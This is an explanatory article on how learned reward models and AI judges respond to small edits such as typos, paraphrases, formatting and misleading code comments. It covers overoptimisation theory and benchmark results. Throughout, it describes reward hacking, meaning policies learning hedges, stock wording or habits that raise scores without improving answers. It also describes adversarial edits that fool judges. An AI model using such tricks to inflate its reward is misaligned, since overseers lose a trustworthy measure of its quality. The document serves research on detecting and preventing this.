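# Robustness of learned reward classifiers to small edits and partial inputs

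## How reward classifiers are used and why small errors matter

A reward classifier is a trained model that scores the outputs of another AI system. Developers use it as a stand-in for human judgement, because training a modern language model requires judging far more answers than they could pay people to read. Researchers call the system being scored the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. It is usually a language model, whose outputs are answers to prompts, but it can also be a robot or a game-playing agent, whose outputs are stretches of behaviour.

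The classifier learns from a limited set of examples, so it makes mistakes, some of them obvious to a person. It can give two equally good answers different scores because one contains a typo or a bold heading, or give a high score to a fragment that answers nothing. On a sample of ordinary outputs, such errors may be too rare or too small to have much effect on the classifier's measured accuracy. They matter when someone uses the score to choose outputs or train the policy, because both processes search for the outputs that score highest, whether or not those scores are deserved.

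### What a reward classifier returns

The simplest kind of reward classifier, called a reward model, returns a single number for a prompt and a response. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) builds its reward models by adding a small layer to a language model with 70 billion parameters. This layer converts the language model's internal state at the end of the response into a score. Other classifiers take two outputs for the same task and return a preference between them.

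A third kind, the generative judge, is a language model prompted or trained to give a verdict in words, often YES or NO. It may write a critique first. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports failing to get a generative judge to work with an ordinary chat model and concludes that the judge has to be a model that reasons before it responds. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge that gives a separate yes/no verdict on each item of a rubric, such as whether a medical answer names the right diagnosis. The reward is the weighted share of items that the answer satisfies, so errors change it in jumps. With three items weighted 5, 3 and 2, one wrong verdict on the first item moves the reward by half its range.

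Most reward models learn from preference pairs, meaning two outputs for the same task with a label on the better one. The standard training loss, the Bradley–Terry loss, turns the difference between the two scores into a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

loss = −log P(the preferred output beats the other)

Suppose the classifier gives 1.5 to the preferred output and 0.5 to the other. The difference is 1, so the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31, and training would adjust the scores much more strongly. If the preferred output scored 3 points higher than the other, the loss would be only 0.05 and the pair would have little effect on training.

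The training loss depends only on the difference between the two outputs' scores. Adding ten to every score doesn't change the loss, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself. Training on pairs of finished answers also doesn't directly determine how the classifier scores a partial answer. The label shows which output was better but not why, so if the better outputs in the data tend to be longer, a classifier can lower its loss by adding points for length.

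### Choosing outputs and training on them

The simpler use of a score is best-of-n sampling. The policy produces n outputs for a prompt, the classifier scores them all, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. This changes no weights but takes n times the computation.

In reinforcement learning, the policy produces outputs, the classifier scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that if training only maximizes the expected score, the optimal policy puts all of its probability on the single top-scoring output. This would happen even if the score captured human preferences perfectly. In practice, the policy's text loses fluency and variety.

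The usual remedy is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

objective = average score − β × KL(policy, starting model)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average, over outputs the policy produces, of the logarithm of the policy's probability for an output divided by the starting model's probability for it. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The coefficient β sets how much the score must rise to offset a given amount of drift.

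In *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models, Lambert notes that many recent recipes for reasoning models and agents leave out the penalty, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3. Lambert and colleagues tried a small penalty in an experiment, found that it made training collapse less severe but lowered the reward, and dropped it. These recipes mostly get their reward from a verification function, such as a program that checks an answer, and Lambert considers such rewards much less prone to over-optimisation than learned reward models. The case for leaving out the penalty is weaker when a learned classifier supplies the reward.

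### How a search turns up rare errors

Suppose 1 output in 1,000 contains a feature that undeservedly raises its score above that of every ordinary output. Best-of-n selects an output with this feature whenever the batch contains at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That probability is 0.1% for a single output, about 6% for n = 64, and about 63% for n = 1,000, even though the classifier is the same in each case. An accuracy test on 1,000 typical outputs would include one such output on average, which would be easy to miss.

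*Whether or Where* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows more generally that if two reward models agree everywhere except on the top fraction δ of outputs, the expected quality of their best-of-n choices can differ by at most the full range of quality times 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ. A defect in the top thousandth therefore has little effect until n approaches a thousand. At n = 64, about half of all selections come from the top 1% of scores, which barely count in an average over all outputs.

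The harm depends on how the errors are distributed. Gui and colleagues model the score as true quality plus independent noise. If the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped), increasing n keeps helping. If it is heavy-tailed (very large errors are unusual but far from negligible), then as n grows, an extreme score eventually carries no information about quality, and the selected output is no better on average than a random one. Rare large boosts look more like the heavy-tailed case, at least over practical values of n.

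Real reward models are less fragile than this might suggest. Gui and colleagues tested 65 combinations of task and learned reward model and found few failures at the top of the score range, all of them in code generation. In a separate experiment, four reward models scored 256 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems. When the models saw both the question and the answer, the share of correct choices didn't reliably decline with n for any of them. One model did fail when the question was removed. On the MATH-500 problems its best n fell from 64 to 4, and by n = 256 its share of correct choices was about six percentage points below the peak. When the question was masked but kept its place in the input, the decline was too small to distinguish from chance. The lost information therefore doesn't fully explain the failure, and the format of the input seems to have mattered too.

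Other researchers have seen the decline under ordinary conditions. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that accuracy under standard best-of-n rises and then falls as n grows on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Gui and colleagues found no reliable decline on the same benchmark up to n = 256. Whether accuracy falls presumably depends on the reward model and the number of samples, so good behaviour in one setting is weak evidence about another.

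### How training spreads a small advantage

Best-of-n needs an error big enough to win outright. Reinforcement learning can amplify a much more modest one. The KL-penalised objective has an exact optimum, which Korbak and colleagues derive:

new probability of an output ∝ starting probability × exp(score / β)

In this formula β acts as a temperature, so lowering it shifts probability more sharply towards high scores. If an edit adds 2 points to the score without improving quality, and β is 0.5, the edit multiplies the odds of an output by exp(2 / 0.5), or about 55. If 1% of the starting model's outputs contain the edit, and those outputs are otherwise like the rest, the optimal policy uses it in about 36% of outputs. That share would be about 7% at β = 1 and 97% at β = 0.25.

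The KL penalty does little to prevent this. Raising the frequency of one habit from 1% to 36% adds about 1 nat of KL divergence, whereas best-of-n sampling at n = 64 adds 3.2 nats by the standard formula, log n − (n − 1)/n. A KL budget that most developers would consider cautious therefore allows a bad habit to become much more common, provided that the habit already occurs now and then and adopting it adds little divergence.

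A two-point error is large. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, it means the edited version of an answer beats the unedited one 88% of the time, and a decent test for the edit would catch it. A half-point error corresponds to a 62% preference, which is easy to miss in noisy data. At β = 0.5, this smaller error raises the habit's frequency from 1% to only 2.7%, but at β = 0.1 it raises it to 60%.

These figures are for an idealised optimum, and real training stops short of it or takes another route. But a similar effect has occurred in a commercial product. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT mentioned goblins 175% more often after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI had used one reward signal to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the data sets it audited, this signal gave higher average scores to outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other outputs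 for the same problem. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or roughly 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. Some of that came from the personality's instructions, which asked for playful language. But during training the habit also grew, by nearly the same proportion, in outputs without those instructions, where the reward did not apply. OpenAI suspects a loop in which outputs containing the habit went back into later training data.

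Zhang and colleagues show that errors among the highest-scoring outputs do the most damage, because the formula for the optimal policy weights outputs exponentially by score. A classifier that ranks the best 10% of outputs correctly and misjudges the rest comes close to ideal performance once the KL budget is moderate. If a classifier reverses the order at the top, it looks acceptable at first, but the policy's quality collapses as optimisation continues. Their proof assumes that the score depends only on true quality, so equally good outputs always tie. It therefore doesn't cover cases where typos or formatting give equally good outputs different scores, though the same exponential weighting applies to these errors.

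### Reward hacking and over-optimisation

Reward hacking means that a policy gains score without gaining the quality that the developers wanted the score to measure. Skalse, Howe and colleagues give a stricter, formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, where a proxy reward is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner cares equally about three rooms. If the robot is rewarded only for the attic, it earns more by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which leaves the owner worse off.

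Across all policies, including those that act partly at random, a proxy reward is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Over a finite set of policies, other unhackable proxies exist.

No learned classifier will meet the first standard. But the theorem gives no probability that training will find the bad change of policy, and Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as arguably too strict. How far one can optimise before things go wrong is an empirical question.

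The classic measurement of overoptimization is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 100,000 pairs of outputs labelled by the gold model, then optimised policies against the proxies. The gold score first rose and later fell. It followed d(a − b·d) under best-of-n and d(a − b·log d) under reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and the constants a and b depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve was fitted on data up to n = 1,000 and held when tested up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the decline came later. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model. It worked like stopping early, though they warn that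 this may depend on their training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same curve to methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites a result that the rise and fall is inevitable for a broad class of best-of-n-type methods. "Inevitable" overstates what happens in practice, since Gui and colleagues seldom found a decline. Their theorem allows one only if quality starts to fall at some point as the score rises.

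Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much more preference data would help. In their model, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the logarithm of the number of comparisons and the KL budget. They tested how the gain depends on the number of comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The predicted curve fitted well, although with the smallest proxies they couldn't distinguish it from a plain logarithm. If the gain were strictly proportional to the square root of the logarithm, the 500-fold increase from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by about 40%.

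Collecting more of the same comparisons therefore yields little improvement. But the theory behind this conclusion assumes that the quality of each response is independent of every other, so a label on one answer carries no information about a lightly edited copy. Developers often know that the two are similar in quality, since fixing a typo rarely turns a bad answer into a good one. They can add this knowledge to the training data without asking anyone for more labels.

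## Which changes a score should ignore and which it should register

Suppose a developer believes that two versions of an answer, one with a typo and one without, are about equally good. Before adding this belief to the training data, the developer has to decide what it implies for the scores. The obvious interpretation is that the scores should be equal, but there are others, and a classifier can satisfy one while failing another.

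### Four requirements

Let r(y) be the score of an output y for a given prompt, and let T(y) be an edited version of y.

- Score invariance: r(T(y)) = r(y) for every edit T that preserves meaning and quality. In practice developers allow a small tolerance ε, so that |r(T(y)) − r(y)| ≤ ε.
- Ranking invariance: if r(a) > r(b), then r(T(a)) > r(T(b)), where both outputs undergo the same edit.
- No free gain: r(T(y)) ≤ r(y) for every edit T that adds nothing of value.
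- Bounded change: |r(y′) − r(y)| ≤ L × d(y, y′) for any two outputs, where L is a constant and d measures the size of the difference, for example in changed words.

Suppose a bold heading adds 0.5 to every answer's score. Ranking invariance holds, because two answers that both have headings rank as they did without them. Score invariance and no free gain both fail, and a policy can gain by adding a heading when its answer is compared with answers that lack one. Now suppose a typo lowers some scores by 1 and leaves others unchanged. No answer gains from the typo, but two answers with the same typo may swap ranks.

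Exact score invariance guarantees ranking invariance and no free gain for the same edits. With a tolerance, the guarantee is weaker. If each score can move by 0.1, two answers whose scores differ by 0.15 can change order. If adding a heading and removing it both leave quality unchanged, no free gain means that neither edit may raise the score, so the two versions must score the same. No free gain is weaker than score invariance only when reversing the edit may improve quality, as correcting a typo may.

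Bounded change limits how far an edit can move the score based on the edit's size, regardless of its meaning. With a bound of 0.1 per changed word, inserting "not" into a correct answer can lower its score by at most 0.1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the correct version then has at most a 52.5% chance of beating the negated one. A bound of 2 per word would allow a proper penalty, but it would also let a paraphrase that changes ten words move the score by up to 20.

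Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, propose a stricter standard than score invariance, which is that equally good answers should score the same even if their content differs. One of their prompts asks for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. The reward model Skywork V1 gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, a wrong answer, got −18.8, slightly more than Farah. Across four popular reward models, a good answer clearly outscored a bad one in 93–99% of pairs, but equally good answers had nearly equal scores in only 35–45%.

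Ordinary accuracy tests don't detect when a classifier gives different scores to equally good answers, because they contain only pairs in which one answer is better. If quality comes in whole steps and the classifier's error is always less than half a step, it ranks every such pair correctly but can still give different scores to almost every pair of equally good answers.

### The argument from optimisation

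*reWordBench* (2025) starts from the general principle that machine-learning models should be invariant to small transformations of their inputs. For reward classifiers there is a more specific argument:

1. The policy can produce the edit.
2. The edit leaves quality unchanged.
3. The edit raises the score.
4. Therefore, optimisation will select outputs that contain the edit.

Typos are probably very rare in a policy's outputs. If a particular misspelling appears in one output in a million and raises the score by 2 points, the optimal policy at β = 0.5 would still produce it in only about 55 outputs in a million. Real training wouldn't produce even that increase unless the policy happened to sample the misspelling. Headings, hedges and stock phrases are a more realistic concern, since language models produce them all the time.

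Whether an edit leaves quality unchanged depends on what the developer means by quality. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, give the example of making a text more formal, which is harmless if the criterion is whether its claims fit the evidence, but not if it is tone. They asked three people to compare the original and edited versions in 478 pairs of scientific sentences and label whether one claimed more than the evidence allowed. For changes of format, formality and word order, pairs of annotators agreed at least 97% of the time, nearly always that the edit was harmless. They agreed on only 69% of sentences with padding and 40% of those with added elaboration, so the researchers dropped both types.

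Some of the padding added claims. For example, "as is well known" asserts something that the evidence may not support. In a first batch of 46 padded or elaborated sentences, the majority judged that the claim had changed in 67%. A filter for such phrases cut this to 11%.

People may also value style for its own sake. Chen and colleagues trained a simple predictor on surface features such as length and punctuation, and it reproduced 67% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers. They suggest that these votes may largely reflect a preference about length, but they could not establish this. A developer has a reason to keep a score somewhat sensitive to style if the goal is to please such voters, but not if the goal is correct answers.

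A policy can exploit edits that raise the score without improving the answer, but it learns to avoid edits that lower the score. Preventing exploitation therefore only requires that such edits never raise the score, not that they leave it unchanged. Undeserved penalties cause a different problem, because a correct answer in unusual wording may lose to a worse answer in familiar wording.

An edit that raises an answer's score may have no effect on training. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, samples a group of answers to each prompt and subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score. If all eight answers in a group contain an edit that adds 0.5 to their scores, the mean also rises by 0.5 and the edit cancels out. The same holds for a typo in the prompt that shifts all the answers' scores equally, so ranking invariance usually matters most for edits to prompts. A fixed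 pass mark is an exception, because a shared shift can change whether an answer passes.

The cancellation doesn't help while an edit is still spreading. If only one answer in eight contains it, that answer gains about 0.44 relative to the mean and the others lose about 0.06. Training reinforces the edit until nearly every answer has it, and then does nothing to remove it. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which can magnify tiny errors. Suppose eight equally good answers have identical scores, except that four contain an edit worth 0.02. The division turns that 0.02 difference into a difference of 2.

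When the premises hold, policies learn to make the edit. Viswanathan and colleagues built a reward model from preference pairs, 80% of which favoured a correct answer over an incorrect one. The other 20% paired two answers that were equally correct or equally incorrect, and favoured the one with hedges such as "possibly". A policy trained on the model's scores first became better at the task, then worse as it filled its answers with hedges. The decline was milder when 10% of the pairs favoured hedges.

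In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of a score gain came from wording alone. They trained a small language model on competition mathematics, using only the scores from a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. The average score on held-out problems rose from 0.246 to 0.641. Rephrasing the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics lowered the average to 0.472, so 43% of the gain depended on wording. The rest of the gain wasn't real progress either, since accuracy on the training problems never exceeded about 4%.

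Rephrasing ordinary solutions changed the scores of a larger reward model from the same family by only 0.02 on average. The difference in model size may explain part of the contrast, but the result is also consistent with training selecting for the particular wordings that a classifier overrates.

### Sensitivity and one-word errors

A classifier that gives every output the same score meets all four requirements but is useless because it lacks sensitivity. When an edit makes an output worse, the score should fall by an amount that reflects the damage.

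The length of an edit is a poor guide to how much harm it does. Inserting "not" into "this medicine is safe during pregnancy" reverses the advice. Changing "5 mg" to "5 g" deletes one letter and multiplies the dose by a thousand. A misspelling of "medicine" is just as small but usually does no harm.

Whether a score should register a changed digit in a calculation depends on what the classifier is for. Changing "17 × 6 = 102" to "17 × 6 = 103" makes the line false. If the line is an intermediate step and the final answer is still right, a classifier that checks only final answers should ignore the change, but one that scores each step should register it. In a related test, Tiwari and colleagues changed the numbers in a question but left the solution as it was. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score fell by 0.85 with one process reward model and by 0.45 with another. When they inserted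 an unjustified assumption into the reasoning, the average scores fell by 0.78 and 0.15, respectively. So two classifiers that respond almost identically to rephrasing can respond very differently to errors.

Misleading comments in working code are harder to classify. Suppose a function sorts a list in descending order, as the task requires, but a comment describes the order as ascending. The function passes every test, so a classifier meant to reward correct behaviour should ignore the comment. A classifier meant to reward maintainable code should lower the score, because the next programmer may believe the comment. If the code is broken, a comment claiming that it passed all tests should not raise the score under either criterion.

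Chen and colleagues tested whether seven generative judges ignore harmless minimal edits to scientific claims and register harmful ones. Some harmful edits widened a claim, for instance from one river basin to all basins. Others made it more certain, for instance by deleting "may". The researchers set a cut-off for each judge at which it kept its verdict on at least 90% of harmless edits. On average, the judges kept their verdicts on 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed them on only 31.9% of the harmful ones. They changed their verdicts on 45% of strengthened quantifiers but only 21% of deleted hedges.

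The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, responded to 56% of the harmful edits, and the worst, Llama 4 Scout, to 9%. The average is low partly because the cut-off required high invariance. A less strict cut-off would have caught more harmful edits but also changed more verdicts on harmless ones. Most of the judges were small or inexpensive models, so the average may also understate what the best current judges can do.

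The same two-sided test works for a judge's instructions. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) rewrote the safety rules that judges applied to the behaviour of AI agents. A judge that ignored the rules would pass a test that used only harmless rewrites, so they also switched between strict and lenient rules. Harmless rewrites changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond normal run-to-run variation, while the switch changed 32–71%, almost always in the expected direction. Weng and colleagues call the two responses comparable in strength, but these figures do not seem to support that. Better evidence for their concern about harmless rewrites is that 18–43% of the resulting changes occurred in clear-cut cases.

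### Contrast instructions

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, tested sensitivity by changing the prompt. They used "contrast instructions", which are pairs of similar prompts with different correct answers. For example, one prompt asks what RAM stands for in computing, and the other asks the same about ROM. A reward model should score "Random Access Memory" higher for the first prompt and "Read-Only Memory" higher for the second.

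They drew such pairs from four data sets covering question answering, translation, summarisation and paraphrasing. To find prompts that were similar but not equivalent, they compared prompts with a sentence-embedding model and kept pairs with a cosine similarity between 0.75 and 0.9. They measured response consistency, which is how often a prompt's own answer scores higher than the other prompt's answer, and instruction consistency, which is how often an answer scores higher with its own prompt than with the other one.

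Reward models with 7 billion parameters averaged 53.6% on response consistency and 49.4% on instruction consistency, where guessing would give 50%. Three of the researchers labelled 100 examples, and their majority votes scored about 82% on both. The reward models reached 75.6% on ordinary preference tests from the same data sets, so those tests largely failed to reveal the problem.

For training a policy, poor response consistency is more serious than poor instruction consistency, because it means the model often can't identify which answer fits the prompt. The Bradley–Terry loss compares answers to the same prompt, so the model can score all answers to one prompt higher than all answers to another. This offset can greatly reduce instruction consistency without affecting the choice among answers.

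Tiwari and colleagues found a similar weakness when they paired mathematical solutions with unrelated questions. In their summary statistics, average scores fell by only 0.32 and 0.20 for the two process reward models, but in the text they describe the model with the smaller fall as reliably penalising the mismatch.

Shen and colleagues tried two remedies, neither of which uses contrast instructions as training data. The first, ConvexDA, is a form of augmentation that makes five versions of the responses in each preference pair by replacing words with synonyms. It represents these versions as points in a two-dimensional space, picks one at a corner of the smallest convex shape around the points, and trains on it in place of the original. This favours unusual variants while keeping the training set the same size.

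The second remedy, RewardFusion, works when the reward model scores an output. It looks up training examples whose cosine similarity to the prompt and response exceeds 0.95, and averages the scores:

fused score = sum of (similarity × score) / sum of similarities

The sums include the original example, with a similarity of 1. Together the remedies raised response consistency from 53.6% to 57.3% and instruction consistency from 49.4% to 54.1%. ConvexDA alone raised response consistency to 56.5%, and RewardFusion alone to 55.6%. These gains are small next to the gap with people. Averaging over similar examples could also make a one-word error harder to detect if the vectors for the right and wrong versions are nearly the same.

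Training the reward model directly on contrast instructions improved the policy more. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model on such examples from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, and used it to train a policy. On 500 questions, human raters preferred this policy's answer 42% of the time and the answer of a policy trained with the standard reward model 31% of the time. The average usefulness rating rose from 50.9% to 57.8%, but factuality rose only from 49.1% to 50.0%, so matching answers to prompts better apparently did little to make the answers true.

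### RM-Bench

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models can detect errors when style favors the wrong answer. In one example, a reward model gives 4.48 to a correct sentence describing Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the sentence wrong but lowers the score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raises the score to 4.66.

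The benchmark has 1,327 prompts on chat, safety, mathematics and code, each with a correct and an incorrect response. For chat, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o insert factual errors into good answers, and people checked the results. For mathematics and code, they sampled several GPT-4o solutions and used known answers or automatic tests to pick a correct one and an incorrect one. Every response comes in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists.

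Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect response, both written in the same three styles, which gives nine comparisons. Normal accuracy is measured on the three where the styles match, easy accuracy on the three where the correct response has the more elaborate style, and hard accuracy on the three where the incorrect response does. Normal accuracy therefore measures sensitivity to content, and the gap between easy and hard accuracy shows how much style interferes.

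| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct (tested 2024) | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (2025) | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M (2025) | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

The best model of 2024 by average accuracy did worse than chance on the hard comparisons, where the incorrect response is more elaborate, scoring 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. SOLAR had the opposite bias and did better on these comparisons. A preference for short, plain answers can therefore produce high accuracy on hard comparisons, so one has to interpret that score together with accuracy on the easy ones.

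*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) introduced the much stronger models in the table, the best of which was trained on 40 million preference pairs. But a newer reward model, which *Patterning in Practice* (2026) trained on an older public data set, got only 42.4% on the hard comparisons. Generative judges now do about as well as the stronger models that return a number. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports 91.5% average accuracy with a 27-billion-parameter language model, but only 84.2% with a 122-billion-parameter one.

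RM-Bench seems harder to game than other benchmarks. Chen and colleagues tried to predict the labels of several benchmarks from surface features alone, and got 54.7% right on RM-Bench and 62.4% on RewardBench, an older benchmark. RM-Bench scores also correlate more strongly with the quality of policies trained using the reward models (0.55, against 0.21 for RewardBench), but that comparison covers only four reward models and isn't statistically significant (p = 0.07).

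A classifier may score high on RM-Bench and still miss one-word errors. More than half of the benchmark's pairs are mathematics and code, where the two solutions were sampled separately and may differ in many places. Those differences give a classifier more evidence than a single changed digit would.

### Excessive invariance

A classifier trained to ignore small edits may also learn to ignore those that change the true label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies this failure in image recognition and distinguishes it from the failure in which a classifier changes its answer after a small edit that leaves the true label the same.

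Their argument starts from an input x and the size s of the smallest change that gives it a different true label. By most simple measures of distance, some other inputs with the same true label as x are further away than s. If training makes the classifier constant only up to distance s, it may still misjudge those inputs. If training makes it constant beyond s, it necessarily mislabels the nearby input whose true label has changed, so no choice of distance avoids both errors.

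The argument also applies to text. A harmless paraphrase may change twelve words of a correct answer, while changing a single word can negate it. A classifier that ignores every edit of up to twelve words will therefore also ignore the negation. A distance measure that always placed inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task. Anyone who had such a measure could label an input by copying the label of its nearest neighbour.

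In an experiment on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, researchers made small changes that led people to read a different digit. On successful changes to a few pixels, an ordinary classifier agreed with the new human label 80% of the time, while classifiers trained or designed to resist small changes agreed only 27–58% of the time. One classifier had a mathematical guarantee of 87% accuracy when every pixel could shift by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. On 50 images that a researcher altered by hand within this limit, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The guarantee was correct, but it assumed that changes within the limit never altered the true label.

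Ordinary test data didn't expose the problem because MNIST contains few images close to the border between two digits. Preference data probably has a similar gap, since two sampled answers seldom differ by one crucial word. A reward classifier could then become insensitive to such words without any drop in its measured accuracy.

The argument applies to bounded change and to any rule that identifies harmless edits by their size, but not to score invariance, which concerns only edits that preserve quality. A classifier could in principle ignore all of those edits and still register every harmful one, and Chen and colleagues prove that every combination of invariance and sensitivity is possible. In practice, it is hard to tell the two kinds of edit apart. If a paraphrasing program sometimes drops a "not" and the developer keeps the old label, the classifier learns to ignore negation.

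Tramèr and colleagues found that adding small rotations and shifts, which preserve a digit's identity, to the training data made their robust classifiers agree more often with people. But the classifiers also trained against large pixel changes still did worse than an ordinary classifier.

Evidence from reward classifiers suggests that the tradeoff exists but can often be avoided. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) varied the weight on a training objective that discourages reliance on irrelevant features. Accuracy on mathematical comparisons was stable over a broad range of weights and fell only at the extremes, where the objective began to suppress the preference signal. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) trained judges to resist known biases, which substantially reduced those biases with little or no loss on general benchmarks, including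 RM-Bench. The stronger Skywork models also had both higher normal accuracy and a much smaller gap between easy and hard accuracy.

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) compares generative judges with "decision models", a faster alternative. Adding fake citations changed about 30% of the generative judges' verdicts. The decision models were at least as stable, yet still detected 95–98% of inserted logical fallacies. But both types were vulnerable to changes in emotional tone, and several of the decision models kept only 11–60% of their verdicts when the better answer was rewritten in a different tone.

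Rounding scores has a more direct drawback because it erases some real differences in quality. Viswanathan and colleagues grouped answers with similar scores and gave each group a single reward. For Skywork V1, the share of pairs of equally good answers with nearly equal scores rose from 42% to 53%, while the share of good answers that clearly outscored bad ones fell from 99% to 97%. For another reward model, GRM, the first share rose from 41% to 79%, but the second fell from 97% to 83%. Policies trained on the grouped scores still did as well as or better than those trained on the raw scores, within the noise of the experiment. Losing some real distinctions may therefore be acceptable in training if many false ones are removed.

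## Paraphrases, typos and changes of format

The most direct way to test whether a reward classifier ignores harmless edits is to apply a list of edits to a benchmark and count how many verdicts change. The edits don't depend on the classifier, so the test resembles ordinary variation in prompts and answers more than an attack. *reWordBench* applies 28 such edits to RewardBench, a benchmark in which each prompt has a better and a worse response.

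### The edits and the models

Nine of the edits use templates. For example, they put ten quotation marks on each side of a text, append a random web address, or encode the prompt with a letter-shifting cipher. Another ten imitate natural noise, including paraphrases by the language model Llama-3-70B, repeated translation into Spanish and back, typos, and look-alike characters, such as a Cyrillic "е" in place of a Latin "e". The other nine target particular subjects. They add comments to Python code, swap the format of the final answers in mathematics, or add jailbreak prompts (texts meant to stop a model from refusing) to harmful requests.

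The measure is ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better response scores higher. Putting quotation marks around a response might justify a lower score, but if both responses have them, the better one should still score higher. Most of the edits change both responses in the same way, so they test whether the ranking stays the same. A few treat the two responses differently, for instance by praising only the worse one in a comment, and these come closer to testing whether an edit can raise a response's score without improving it.

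*reWordBench* tested ten reward models that led the RewardBench rankings in December 2024. Seven return a number and have 3 to 27 billion parameters, and the other three are generative judges with 8 or 70 billion. The paper also tested GPT-4o as a judge. The table shows the range of accuracy changes across the ten models for some of the edits.

| Edit | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---:|
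| Ten quotation marks on each side of every text | −2.1 to +3.6 |
| One deleted word in each text | −4.4 to +0.7 |
| Keyboard typos in 30% of words | −16.8 to +6.0 |
| Paraphrase | −15.6 to −7.9 |
| Look-alike characters | −39.0 to −19.8 |
| Swapped answer formats (mathematics) | −22.6 to +0.9 |
| "# bad" after each line of both programs | −19.5 to +22.0 |
| "# bad" in the correct program, "# good" in the incorrect one | −86.0 to −34.8 |

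### Results

The misleading comments reduced accuracy the most. One reward model went from preferring the correct program 96.3% of the time to 10.4% once the comments favoured the incorrect one. Eight of the ten models fell below the 50% expected from guessing. The models used the comments as evidence of quality, although comments have no effect on what the code does. Reduced readability alone doesn't explain the drop, because adding "# bad" to both programs usually had a much smaller effect.

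In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct solution always puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, and the incorrect one always puts it under the heading "# Answer". Swapping the two formats lowered the accuracy of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 from 95.3% to 72.7%. Suppose the model scores the box a fixed amount b higher than the heading, and the content of the correct solution q higher than that of the incorrect one. The score difference is then q + b before the swap and q − b after it. The verdict changes only if q lies between −b and b, that is, if the format outweighs the content. On this assumption, the format outweighed the content in 22.6% of the pairs, and the model's accuracy with matching formats would lie between 72.7% and 95.3%.

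*reWordBench* suggests that the reward models have overfitted to these answer formats. Overfitting may be only part of the explanation, because GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, fell from 79% to 59% under the same swap. Language models in general may be biased toward boxed answers.

Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of all ten models, but some of this loss may have occurred because the paraphrases changed the meaning. Llama-3-70B was told to keep the meaning exactly the same, but the researchers checked only a small number of the results by hand. Other edits in the natural family clearly changed the meaning. In one example, back-translation turned an instruction to name two ocean animals into a statement that began "It names two animal species", and a conversion to speech and back turned the answer "Dolphin and shark" into "Dolphin in Shark".

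As a safeguard, three of the noisier edits had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original text. This is a weak requirement, since the contrast instructions of Shen and colleagues have similarities of at least 0.75 but different correct answers. Their similarities may have been computed with a different embedding model, however.

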